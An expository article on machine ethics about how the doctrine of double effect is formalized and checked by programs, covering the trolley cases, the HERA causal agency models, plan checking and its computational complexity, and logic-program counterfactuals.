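# Formalizing the doctrine of double effect and learning moral rules from human verdicts in machine ethics

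## What the doctrine says and two ways of giving a machine a moral rule

The doctrine of double effect is a principle of moral philosophy about acts that do both good and harm. It holds that a harm one may not bring about as a means may sometimes be permissible as a side effect of a good act. A side effect here is a result that the agent foresees but that does not help achieve the agent's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bomber pilots, one who kills civilians to break the enemy's will and another who attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even if both raids kill the same number of people with the same certainty, the doctrine condemns the first and can allow the second.

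Machine ethics tries to give artificial agents moral rules. Some researchers in the field have written the doctrine of double effect as conditions that a program can check. Others have collected people's judgments about particular situations and had a program find a rule that fits them. Both groups rely on the same few thought experiments and have trouble deciding what counts as a "means".

### The four conditions

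Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for the idea. In a thirteenth-century article that the online library CCEL carries as *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas argued that one act can have two effects of which the agent intends only one. A man may therefore defend his life even if his attacker dies, provided he uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic moralists made a general test out of this. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, gave what is now the standard statement of it in 1949. An agent may perform an act that she foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if four things are true together:

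- Nature of the act: the act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
- Intention: the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- Means: the bad effect does not produce the good one. This clause is the means condition.
- Proportionality: there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The New Catholic Encyclopedia's version, which the Stanford entry quotes, adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. A program that follows this version has to compare the act with every alternative open to the agent. Mangan's wording does not explicitly require this comparison.

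The intention and means conditions overlap, but they are distinct. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, pointed out that a person strictly intends both the ends she aims at and the means she chooses to reach them, so a harm she chooses as a means is also an intended harm. But the means condition concerns what causes what, while the intention condition concerns the agent's goals. Someone who diverts a runaway vehicle away from a crowd, and is glad of the chance to kill an enemy standing in its new path, breaks the intention condition but not the means condition, because the enemy's death does nothing to save the crowd. A program therefore needs a model of causes to check the means condition and some record of the agent's goals to check the intention condition.

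The doctrine also does not excuse every harm that an agent merely foresees. Foot gives the example of merchants who sold oil for cooking, knowing it was poisonous. They did not aim at anyone's death, but Foot still counts them as murderers because earning a living could not justify the result.

Mangan called the principle a guide to prudent judgment, "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula", and admitted that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions. An engineer who writes the four conditions as code turns the principle into such a formula and has to choose one reading wherever the moralists disagree.

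### The switch and the footbridge

Foot also introduced the example that started the trolley literature. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. Foot compared this driver to a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing and executing an innocent man. Each choice trades one life for five, yet most people accept the driver's choice and are appalled by the judge's. The doctrine's explanation is that the judge's plan requires the innocent man's death, while the driver's plan does not require anyone to die. If the man on the track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar.

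The moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem and added the footbridge case in a 1976 paper, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). The versions here follow her *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five track workers who cannot get clear in time. A bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man and can save the five only by pushing him over the railing into the trolley's path, which will kill him.

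Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everyone she had asked thought the push impermissible. Each of these judgments is a verdict, meaning a person's judgment that an option in a case (a described situation with its options) is permissible, forbidden or preferable. The four conditions give the same verdicts.

| Condition | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
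| Nature of the act | Holds: turning a trolley is neutral in itself | Doubtful: shoving someone off a bridge already looks like a wrong |
| Intention | Holds: the bystander aims to save the five and only foresees the death | Fails on the usual reading: the bystander aims at the collision that kills the man |
| Means | Holds: the five live because the trolley leaves their track | Fails: the five live because the man's body stops the trolley |
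| Proportionality | Holds: five lives against one | Holds: five lives against one |

Proportionality gives the same result in both columns, so counting lives cannot separate the cases. The usual account separates them by the means condition. But the push may also fail the condition on the nature of the act. Thomson explained the footbridge verdict by arguing that toppling a person off a bridge infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. On that explanation, double effect plays no part in the verdict.

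The intention row raises a further difficulty. Strictly, the bystander on the bridge needs only the man's body on the track, since the plan would still work if the man survived the collision. The bystander could therefore claim not to intend the death. Foot mocked this defence by imagining potholers trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. They blow him up with dynamite and explain that they never wanted to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Philosophers call the difficulty the problem of closeness, meaning the question of how close a harm must be to the chosen means to count as part of the means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. A programmer faces this problem when deciding whether "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are one effect or two.

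Thomson also considered a simple test for whether an agent uses one person as a means to save five. The agent does so only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person vanished just beforehand. The switch would still save the five if the worker on the side track vanished, but without the man on the bridge, the agent would have no one to push and could not save them. This is an informal version of what is now called a counterfactual test, which checks whether the good effect would still have occurred without the harm.

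Thomson thought the test too simple. In her loop variant, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would reach them that way if the one worker's body did not stop it. His body is now necessary to save them, so the test counts him as a means, yet Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. Foot described a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. As in the switch case, one person dies and five are saved. The doctrine seems to allow this, because the death helps no one and is plainly a side effect, but Foot and Thomson both thought it wrong. If their verdicts are right, the means condition rules out some permissible acts, and the doctrine as a whole still allows some wrong ones.

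Foot argued against double effect in the paper that gave machine ethics its favourite test case for the doctrine. She concluded that our judgments about these cases depend mostly on a different distinction, between the strict duty not to injure people and the weaker duty to aid them. The driver must choose between injuring five people and injuring one, whereas the judge would injure one person to aid others.

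### Writing a rule and learning one

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) sorts the field into top-down and bottom-up approaches. In a top-down approach, a programmer writes a principle from moral theory by hand as a set of conditions, and the program checks each proposed act against them. In a bottom-up approach, the programmer supplies examples and the program generalizes from them. When the examples are cases with people's verdicts attached, the result is an induced rule.

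A rule learned from examples can be as readable as one written by hand. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. Dyoub and colleagues favour it for ethics because it can work from few examples and people can inspect the rules it produces. Many other learning methods store what they learn as numbers that nobody can read as a rule.

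Suppose such a program receives just two verdicts, that throwing the switch is permissible and that pushing the man is forbidden. It might return "an act is forbidden if it uses a harm as a means" or "an act is forbidden if the agent lays hands on the victim". Several different rules can fit the same verdicts equally well, as these two do, and this is called underdetermination. More cases can eliminate some of the competing rules, but only if the rules disagree about those cases.

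The hand-written approach avoids that search but needs a principle to start from, and moral philosophers have not agreed on one. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives this disagreement as the reason engineers cannot simply implement a settled theory. The paper also explains why a constraint is attractive. A reinforcement learning agent learns by collecting numerical rewards, so the obvious way to teach it ethics is to attach rewards to outcomes. That tends towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. If the reward counts only lives, pushing the man scores the same as throwing the switch. A flat ban on killing would rule out both. Double effect is a middle position that lets an agent pursue good outcomes even if this does some harm to others, but restricts how the agent may pursue them.

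Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, add that experiments have found ordinary people's choices in line with the doctrine, and that it plays a central role in many legal systems. Their case for computing the doctrine quickly depends heavily on the assumption that people will expect machines to handle dilemmas in human-like ways and to justify what they do.

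The legal scholar John Mikhail had already put trolley judgments into symbols in a 2011 account of the principles he believed people follow without being able to state them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call his treatment careful but "not amenable to automation". Such notation leaves some inferences to the human reader, but a program needs every one spelled out, including that a stopped trolley will not hit anyone further along the track.

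### Four pieces of notation

The versions that do run use tools from logic and the study of causation. The simplest is the counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different, such as "if nobody had been standing on the side track, the five would still have lived."

A program can work out whether such a statement is true by using structural equations, each of which sets the value of one variable from the values of its direct causes. A value of 1 means true and 0 means false. In the footbridge case, `Hit := Push` means that the trolley hits the man exactly when the bystander pushes him, and `Saved := Hit` means that the five survive exactly when the trolley hits him. To ask what would have happened without the collision, the program leaves `Push` at 1, overrides the first equation by setting `Hit` to 0, and recalculates. `Saved` drops to 0, so the collision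 was needed to save the five. In the switch case, the equations are `Saved := Switch` and `Death := Switch`. Setting `Death` to 0 while `Switch` stays at 1 leaves `Saved` at 1, so the death was not needed.

A logic-program rule has a conclusion, called the head, and a list of conditions, called the body. For example:

`permissible(X) :- saves_more(X), not harm_as_means(X).`

An act X is permissible if it saves more lives than it takes and the program can safely assume that it does not use a harm as a means. The `not` in this rule marks an assumption that new information can overturn, so adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Dyoub and colleagues think this suits ethical rules, which allow exceptions. But if the program cannot derive that the push uses the man as a means, the push is permissible under this rule.

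A modal operator attaches to a whole statement and marks it as something that an agent knows, believes, intends or ought to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write K(a, t, φ) for "agent a knows at time t that φ". They use an example to show why ordinary logic is inadequate. An agent investigating a killing knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe is the owner, but the agent does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, the program could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive a contradiction. Intention raises the same problem. Turning the trolley and killing the worker may be the same act, but a bystander can intend to turn the trolley without intending to kill. A program that allowed one description to replace the other could not express the distinction on which the doctrine rests. Blocking the replacement does not settle where the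 distinction falls, however, and the potholers could still claim that they did not intend to kill.

### Fitting verdicts and having authority

Researchers can test whether a rule reproduces people's verdicts by comparing the two on enough cases. A high score on this comparison does not show that a machine ought to follow the rule, because that depends on the rule's authority.

Agreement on a verdict does not show which rule produced it. Foot rejected the doctrine but agreed with its verdicts on the driver and the judge. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) put the switch case to five leading language models. All five answered "permissible", which is also the verdict of double effect, but labelled their reasoning utilitarian. Such labels are weak evidence of what produced the answers, but the verdict is no better, since both theories permit pulling the switch.

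The verdicts can also change. In 2008 Thomson argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley, contradicting both of her earlier papers. A rule that matched her 1985 verdicts perfectly would have accurately described what she thought then, but by her 2008 view it would have been bad guidance.

A rule that fits the trolley cases may still be wrong for the machine that has to use it. The Stanford entry discusses the suggestion that a self-driving car might treat the switch case as a precedent for swerving. But Thomson's bystander has no special duty to anyone on either track, while a car carries passengers and may be heading for pedestrians who, by staying on the pavement, never accepted the risks that drivers take on.

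## Checking acts and plans in a causal model

To apply the whole doctrine, a program needs a model of causes, a record of the agent's goals and some measure of good and bad. Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark combined the three in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016). He took causal graphs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and a logic of agency from the philosopher John Horty, then added intentions and utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad something is. Whether the doctrine permits an act then depends on whether a certain formula is true in the model, which a computer can check. Bentzen tried the method on a dilemma that the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues had studied with robots.

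In a 2016 abstract, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, Bentzen argued that formal models can bridge the gap between engineers and moral philosophers because they require people to make their assumptions explicit. He himself assumes that an intention is a set of consequences. The modeller specifies that set, so the program never has to work out what an agent intends.

Bentzen reserved double effect for disasters and war, where a robot may be unable to avoid harming someone. For most civilian robots he preferred a rule that an act should make things better for most of the people it affects and worse for nobody, and for very remote cases he preferred plain utilitarianism. He acknowledged that it is hard to draw precise boundaries between these contexts.

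### Causal agency models

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned this kind of semantics into a software library. HERA is short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". Its user describes a case as a causal agency model, which is a graph of true-or-false variables for actions and consequences, with utilities and intentions attached. Formally the model is a tuple (A, C, F, I, u, W):

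- A is the set of action variables, such as throwing the switch and refraining.
- C is the set of consequence variables, such as the death of the worker on the side track.
- F is the set of structural equations, one for each consequence.
- I gives each action its own set of intentions.
- u assigns a whole number to each action and consequence. Consequences that fail to happen can have utilities too, so that a survival counts as good.
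- W is the set of options. Exactly one action is true in each.

The equations must be acyclic so that the program can start from the chosen action and calculate each consequence in turn. An agent's intentions must include the act itself, be consistent with each other, and otherwise include only consequences that the act influences.

HERA defines cause by the but-for test. In a given option, y is a but-for cause of z if both are true and z becomes false when the program forces y to be false. In the paper's notation, M, w ⊨ y ∧ z and M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬z, where M is the model and w the option. This is the counterfactual test from the footbridge example, applied to any pair of variables. Courts also use this test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

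### The switch and the lying robot

Two equations model the switch case, `OneDies := Throw` and `FiveDie := not Throw`. The death of the one person has a utility of −1 and the deaths of the five have −5, while their survival has +1 and +5 respectively. The bystander intends to throw the switch and to keep the five alive.

The second case concerns a care robot that has to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat well. Mr Smith has no motivation, so the robot motivates him by lying that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. The equations form a chain: `FalseBelief := Lie`, `Motivated := FalseBelief`, `Exercises := Motivated`, `Healthy := Exercises`. The false belief has a utility of −1, and Mr Smith's health has a utility of +5. The robot intends only his health.

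HERA splits the intention condition in two, which gives five conditions where Mangan had four.

| Condition | Formal test | Throwing the switch | Lying to Mr Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | u(act) ≥ 0 | Holds: the act is neutral | Holds: the act is neutral |
| No bad intention | Every intended consequence has u ≥ 0 | Holds | Holds |
| Some good intention | At least one intended consequence has u > 0 | Holds: five lives, +5 | Holds: health, +5 |
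| Means | No consequence with u < 0 is a but-for cause of one with u > 0 | Holds | Fails |
| Proportionality | The utilities of the act's consequences add up to more than 0 | Holds: −1 + 5 = 4 | Holds: −1 + 5 = 4 |

The switch passes the means condition because the worker's death does nothing to save the five. To check the lie, the program sets `FalseBelief` to 0 and leaves `Lie` at 1. `Motivated`, `Exercises` and `Healthy` then all drop to 0, so the robot reaches the good result through the bad one. The two totals are identical, so only the position of the harm in the graph makes one act permissible and the other forbidden. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself can instead attach the −1 to the lie, which then fails the condition on the nature of the act.

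The proportionality test is much cruder than the rest. Mangan required a proportionately grave reason, but HERA's test passes any act with a total above zero, so diverting a trolley onto four people to save five would pass with a total of 1. The New Catholic Encyclopedia's version of the doctrine also requires comparing the act with its alternatives, which HERA's test does not do. If the bystander had a second lever that stopped the trolley without hurting anyone, HERA's double-effect formula would still permit pulling the original one.

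Refraining raises a different problem, because it has no consequences for the double-effect formula to evaluate. HERA gives refraining its own action variable, which appears in no equation, so refraining never causes anything. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) explains that this is how the models separate causing harm from letting it happen. The HERA paper's table marks refraining "not applicable" in all three cases, while its text calls refraining permissible in the switch and lying cases. Taken literally, the five conditions would forbid refraining, because the agent cannot intend any good consequence by an act that influences nothing, and the utilities of its consequences add up to 0. If lying is forbidden and the formula also forbids staying silent, the robot has no permissible option.

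### A man who would drown anyway

HERA's third case is a boat that is about to sink because it carries too much weight. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he will die, but the boat will stay afloat and the other three passengers will live. Otherwise all four drown. There are three equations:

`Sinks := not Throw`

`ManDies := Throw or Sinks`

`ThreeDie := Sinks`

HERA permits the throw. Lindner and colleagues concede that this looks like a breach of the means condition but reply that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death. If the program sets `Throw` to 0, `Sinks` becomes 1 and `ManDies` stays at 1. The man would have died anyway, so his death is not a consequence of the act, and the five conditions apply only to consequences.

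This conclusion is odd, since the crew have just thrown the man into the sea, and it comes from a well-known weakness of the but-for test. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect and thereby stops a second cause from producing it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise, so the but-for test does not count Suzy's throw as a cause. On the boat, throwing the man overboard preempts the sinking in the same way.

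The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, whose earlier work with Pearl inspired HERA's definition, offers a remedy in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which revises the definition the two published in 2001. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the revised version as letting the tester hold some facts at their actual values while removing the suspected cause. In the boat case, the boat stayed afloat, so the tester can hold `Sinks` at 0. Setting `Throw` to 0 then gives `ManDies` = 0, so the throw did cause the death. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) repairs the test differently, by removing the preempted actions together with the actual cause before checking whether the effect still follows.

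The HERA paper mentions Halpern's more elaborate definitions in a footnote and sets them aside as irrelevant to its purposes. They are relevant to the question of who killed the man, but they would not change HERA's verdict. If the program counted his death among the consequences of the throw, the total would be 3 − 1 = 2, still above zero. To check the means condition, the program sets `ManDies` to 0 and leaves `Throw` at 1. The boat stays afloat and the three still live, so his death is not what saves them.

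The throw passes because the equations treat the man's leaving the boat and his dying as two events, and only the first keeps the boat afloat. Foot's potholers relied on the same distinction to excuse themselves. If the modeller added a variable for the man's being in the sea and gave it a negative utility, the survival of the three would depend on that variable and the same formula would forbid the throw. A better theory of causation can correct the claim that the crew did not cause the death, but the modeller must still choose which events to include, and here that choice decides whether the means condition holds.

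A more natural defence of the throw is that it leaves nobody worse off. HERA can also express this defence, using a separate rule called the Pareto principle, which forbids an option if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The biggest person dies either way and the other three die only if the crew do nothing, so the principle permits the throw and forbids refraining. In the switch case it permits both options, because someone dies under each option who would live under the other.

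### Several principles in one robot

The library includes utilitarianism too. Its creators chose to present these three principles because they lead to different verdicts on the three dilemmas.

| Case | Utilitarianism | Double effect | Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Requires throwing it | Permits throwing it | Permits either option |
| Boat | Requires the throw | Permits the throw | Requires the throw |
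| Lying robot | Requires the lie | Forbids the lie | Permits either option |

Lindner and colleagues see this variety as an advantage. More people may accept an act that several principles permit, and a robot can show hesitation or ask for help when the principles conflict. Designers can also give different robots different moral outlooks. Unlike Bentzen's abstract, the HERA paper does not say which principle suits which situation, so a robot that has to act when the principles conflict needs another rule.

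The group built HERA into a prototype robot called IMMANUEL. A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a model, takes a causal agency model and a principle and returns a verdict and the conditions that the act meets or breaks. The robot then selects stored sentences and gestures to match. If someone asks about the lie, it can reply that double effect forbids lying because the lie would use a bad means. Lindner and Möllney later added a way to extract the smallest sets of facts that guarantee a verdict, and the facts without which the verdict would have been different. HERA derives the verdict and the explanation from the same formula, so the explanation gives the reasons that determined the verdict.

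In a 2018 pilot study by Hanna Stellmach and Felix Lindner, summarized in *Felix Lindner Publications*, 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining its decision in a moral dilemma with either certainty or doubt. The results suggested that people who did not already know the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same act when it expressed doubt.

HERA can also represent a robot's uncertainty about what people value by assigning probabilities to several causal agency models. The HERA paper demonstrates this with a deliberately silly problem in which the robot can either bake a cake or kill three people, and does not know whether cakes or deaths are good. Each of the four possible combinations has its own model, with a starting probability of 0.25. The robot assumes that people praise good things with probability 0.8 and bad things with probability 0.2, and that they sanction bad things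 with probability 0.8 and good things with probability 0.2. After the robot sees someone praise a cake, the probability of each of the two models in which cakes are good rises to 0.4. After it sees someone sanction a death, the probability of the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad rises to 0.64. The robot then assigns a probability of 0.8 to double effect permitting baking and 0.2 to it permitting killing.

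The remaining 0.2 comes from the models in which deaths are good. The double-effect formula permits killing in those models because killing is a neutral act with a good result that the agent intends. The formula restricts how goods and harms may be connected, but it does not specify what is good or harmful. That could be learned from people's praise and sanctions without changing the formula.

An engineer still has to supply the causal equations, which Lindner and colleagues name as a limitation. Another is that the models do not represent people as such, so the program cannot tell whether the person an act harms is also the person it benefits, as when a patient endures a painful treatment.

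### From single acts to plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the method to these. Checking each step separately against the conditions does not work. A step-by-step utilitarian check would forbid any step that temporarily makes things worse, even if a much better outcome depended on it. A step-by-step check for harm used as a means could miss a harm that happens in the second step and only becomes useful in the fifth.

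The planning version describes the world by facts, such as `lever = left`. The agent's own actions change these facts, and so do outside events at fixed times, such as the trolley moving forward. Every fact and every action of the agent has a utility. The agent also has a goal, a set of facts that should be true at the end, and this replaces HERA's list of intentions. A plan is permissible under double effect if:

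- no action in it has a negative utility;
- at least one goal fact is good;
- no goal fact is bad;
- no bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal fact;
- the utilities of all the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

The last condition depends on the whole final state, whereas HERA's depends only on what the act causes. The modeller therefore has to leave out facts unrelated to the act. If the model included ten deaths from an unrelated accident at −1 each, the total for throwing the switch would fall from 4 to −6 and the rescue would become impermissible.

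The program again uses a counterfactual to test whether a harmful effect is a means. It deletes the effect from the plan, reruns the plan, and checks whether the goal still comes true. If the deletion makes a later action impossible, the program skips that action and continues. The footbridge model uses a single fact, `man = deadOnTrack`, for both the man's being in the way and his being dead. Without that effect of the push, the man is still on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so the program counts his death as a means. Because one fact covers both conditions, the excuse that worked in the boat case is not available here. The push also fails the first condition of the doctrine, because the model assigns pushing a utility of −1.

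In the earlier workshop version of *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) explained why they wanted a counterfactual test for means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had proposed that one effect is a means to another if some action requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. Suppose a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob and then Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and serving Alice comes later, so the definition absurdly makes Bob's wanting tea a means to Alice's having it. If the program deletes Bob's wish and reruns the plan, Bob goes without tea but Alice still gets hers, so his wish is not a means to her having tea.

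Deleting an effect is harder when the effect occurs more than once in a plan. Suppose a plan switches on an electric lamp and lights a candle to make an object in the room visible. Both actions light the room. If the program deletes this effect from only one action, the other still lights the room and the object remains visible. The program must delete both occurrences to show that lighting the room was the means to making the object visible.

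Deleting every occurrence at once does not work in general either. If a plan twice presses a button that toggles a light, the light ends up as it began. Deleting both presses gives the same result, so the presses look irrelevant, but deleting only one changes the result. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a fact is a means if deleting some subset of its occurrences would stop the goal from coming true. The number of non-empty subsets to try grows from three for an effect that occurs twice to more than a billion for one that occurs thirty times.

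This definition also separates the question of whether a harm was avoidable from the question of whether it was used as a means, which the HERA paper conflated in its answer about the boat. Lindner and colleagues construct a small example in which the harm will occur whatever the agent does, but the agent's plan reaches its goal only because the agent causes the harm early. The plan satisfies a rule against causing avoidable harm but breaks the rule against using harm as a means, which applies even to harm that would have happened anyway.

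### How hard the checks are

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces the classes for readers from philosophy. A problem is in P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Most theorists treat this as the boundary of what is practical. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence, such as a filled-in sudoku grid, that a computer can check that quickly, even if finding the evidence is slow. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has such evidence. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. It includes the other three classes, and most researchers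 believe it is larger than any of them. A "complete" problem is one of the hardest in its class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

Lindner and colleagues placed the checking of a given plan in these classes.

| Principle | What the checker has to consider | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty, act by act | The utility of each action, once | Linear time |
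| Double effect | Subsets of the occurrences of each harmful effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Every state that any available plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |

When a rule of duty depends only on each act's own value, the program checks a plan by reading through it once, so the checking time is proportional to the plan's length.

Four of the five double-effect conditions are also quick to check, so all the difficulty comes from the means condition. To show that a plan violates it, it is enough to identify a harmful effect and a set of its occurrences. The program can then delete those occurrences, rerun the plan and check that the goal fails. To show that a plan is permissible, the program has to establish that no such set exists, and nobody knows a general method that avoids searching through an enormous number of sets. This is characteristic of co-NP problems, in which a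 "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly but a "yes" answer may have no known short evidence.

Utilitarian checking is harder because the plan has to be at least as good as every alternative. A better alternative would prove the plan impermissible, but it might be too long to write down as evidence, and finding out whether one exists is a full planning problem. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) gives a matching result for a different formal system, where deciding whether a moral problem is also a moral conflict means searching through the available plans and is also PSPACE-complete.

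The proof that double effect is so hard relies on a puzzle called 3SAT. A 3SAT puzzle has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". To solve it, one has to find values that satisfy every clause at once. 3SAT is NP-complete. Lindner and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a plan, and they spell out the construction for the simpler rule against avoidable harm. That rule forbids a plan if skipping some of its actions would have prevented a harm. The plan runs as follows:

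1. For each variable, one action changes it from false to true. Skipping the action leaves the variable false, so every choice of which actions to skip corresponds to one attempt at the puzzle.
2. For each clause, one action marks the clause as satisfied if at least one of its three parts is true.
3. A further action achieves the goal. If all the clauses carry the mark, it also removes a harm that was there from the start.
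4. The last action brings the harm back.

If the whole plan is carried out, it ends with the harm in place. Preventing the harm requires skipping the last action and choosing which actions in the first group to skip so that every clause is satisfied, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. The plan is therefore impermissible exactly when the puzzle is solvable, and a program that could judge all such plans quickly could solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. For double effect, the authors only sketch the change. The program deletes effects instead of skipping actions, outside events set the variables according to which effects remain, and the goal gets a utility of 2 so that the proportionality condition holds.

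These results concern the worst case. Stenseke points out that an intractable problem is still manageable when its inputs are small. At a billion combinations a second, a search over five items is instant, but one over fifty takes about thirteen days and one over sixty takes more than thirty-six years. For the means condition, the computing time depends on how often the same harmful effect occurs in the plan. A plan in which one person dies once has a single occurrence to delete, however many other steps it contains. Checking takes longest for plans that repeat a harm many times, for example by deceiving the same person at every step.

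Double effect also loses its advantage over utilitarianism when the robot has to find a permissible plan instead of checking one it already has. If nothing in the model is bad and the goal is good, any plan that reaches the goal is permissible. Finding a permissible plan is therefore at least as hard as planning in general, which Stenseke notes is often PSPACE-complete.

A better causal test would also require more computation. To run HERA's but-for check on a single act, the program only has to recalculate the equations once for each variable it overrides. Under Halpern's definition, which gives the sensible answer about the boat, the program also has to search for the right facts to hold fixed. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) cites Halpern's proof that deciding whether something is an actual cause is DP-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP or co-NP. The extra computation makes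 no practical difference with the boat's three consequences, but it could in a model with hundreds.

Lindner and colleagues say that the researchers who wrote the doctrine as logic programs had not raised this combinatorial problem. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds on Lindner and colleagues' plan checker to explain why a plan is impermissible, for instance by reporting that the badness of lying is both a sufficient and a necessary reason for the verdict.

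### One decision rule with different inputs

HERA and the plan checker give each moral theory its own formula and test all the formulas on the same model. In *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning*, the philosopher Gerard Rothfus (2025) instead treats consequentialist and double-effect theories as differing in the inputs to a common decision rule. He represents trolley problems as structural causal models with some additions. He wants to make precise the familiar complaint that consequentialists neglect the causal structure of a choice.

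An example with invented numbers, not Rothfus's, shows why the choice between the two arrangements matters. Both sides pick the option with the highest total. In the footbridge case, a consequentialist enters −1 for each death and +1 for each survivor. Pushing the man scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores −5 + 1 = −4, so the rule selects pushing. A defender of double effect might instead enter −10 for the man's death, because the plan uses it as a means. Pushing then scores −10 + 5 = −5 and refraining still scores −4, so the same rule selects refraining. The two sides agree on the causal model and the decision rule, and disagree only about the value assigned to the man's death.

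But saving enough lives can outweigh any finite weight given to the harm. With fifty people on the track, pushing scores 50 − 10 = 40 and refraining scores −50 + 1 = −49, so even a defender of double effect has to push. HERA's means condition forbids the push whether it saves five people or fifty. For a rule that adds up totals to do the same, the harm would need a weight that no number of lives could match. Some defenders of the doctrine might welcome a limit on the prohibition, since a ban that holds whatever the stakes is hard to accept. Others would say that if saving enough lives can justify the push, the means condition is just another factor to weigh and no longer a constraint.

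## Checking an act with a logic program

HERA stores causal links as equations and recalculates them after overriding a variable. A logic program can do the same with rules. In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya use such a program to work out whether a harm is a means to the agent's goal or only a side effect. They read each rule as a causal link, so `A :- B` means that B brings about A. Their procedure follows one of Pearl's but leaves out probabilities, so a counterfactual is either valid or not valid.

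The counterfactual always takes the form "if the harm had not occurred, the agent would not have reached the goal." If it is valid, the harm was a means to the goal, and the doctrine of double effect forbids the act.

### The two bombers

Pereira and Saptawijaya's main example is the pair of raids that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to illustrate the doctrine. They call the raids terror bombing and tactical bombing, and write a separate short program for each. In their version, each raid ends the war.

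| Terror bombing | Tactical bombing |
|---|---|
| `war_ends :- enemy_terrorized` | `war_ends :- military_target_hit` |
| `enemy_terrorized :- civilians_killed` | `military_target_hit :- tactical_bombing` |
| `civilians_killed :- civilian_target_hit` | `civilians_killed :- tactical_bombing` |
| `civilian_target_hit :- terror_bombing` | |

The procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: the program starts from what happened, which is that civilians died and the war ended. It searches a list of permitted hypotheses for one that explains both facts. The only candidate is the raid, so the program adds the raid as a fact.
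2. Action: the program imposes "civilians not killed" while leaving the raid in place. In the terror program, it adds an exception to the rule for the deaths, which becomes `civilians_killed :- civilian_target_hit, not make_not(civilians_killed)`. It then asserts `make_not(civilians_killed)`, and the rule no longer applies.
3. Prediction: the program recalculates everything else and checks whether the war still ends.

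In the terror program, the enemy is not terrorized without the deaths, so the war does not end. The counterfactual is valid, and the deaths were a means. In the tactical program, the war ends because the raid destroys the military target, which it still does without the deaths. The counterfactual is therefore not valid, and the deaths were a side effect.

The abduction step adds little here, but it matters when the facts have more than one explanation. Pereira and Saptawijaya give the example of a dry forest that burns after lightning strikes it. Without the lightning, the forest would not have burned if the storm was the only source of fire, but it would have burned anyway if someone had also lit a barbecue. The observed facts fit both explanations, and the program's answer depends on which one it assumes. The programmer therefore has to specify which explanation to prefer, such as the one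 with the fewest assumed causes.

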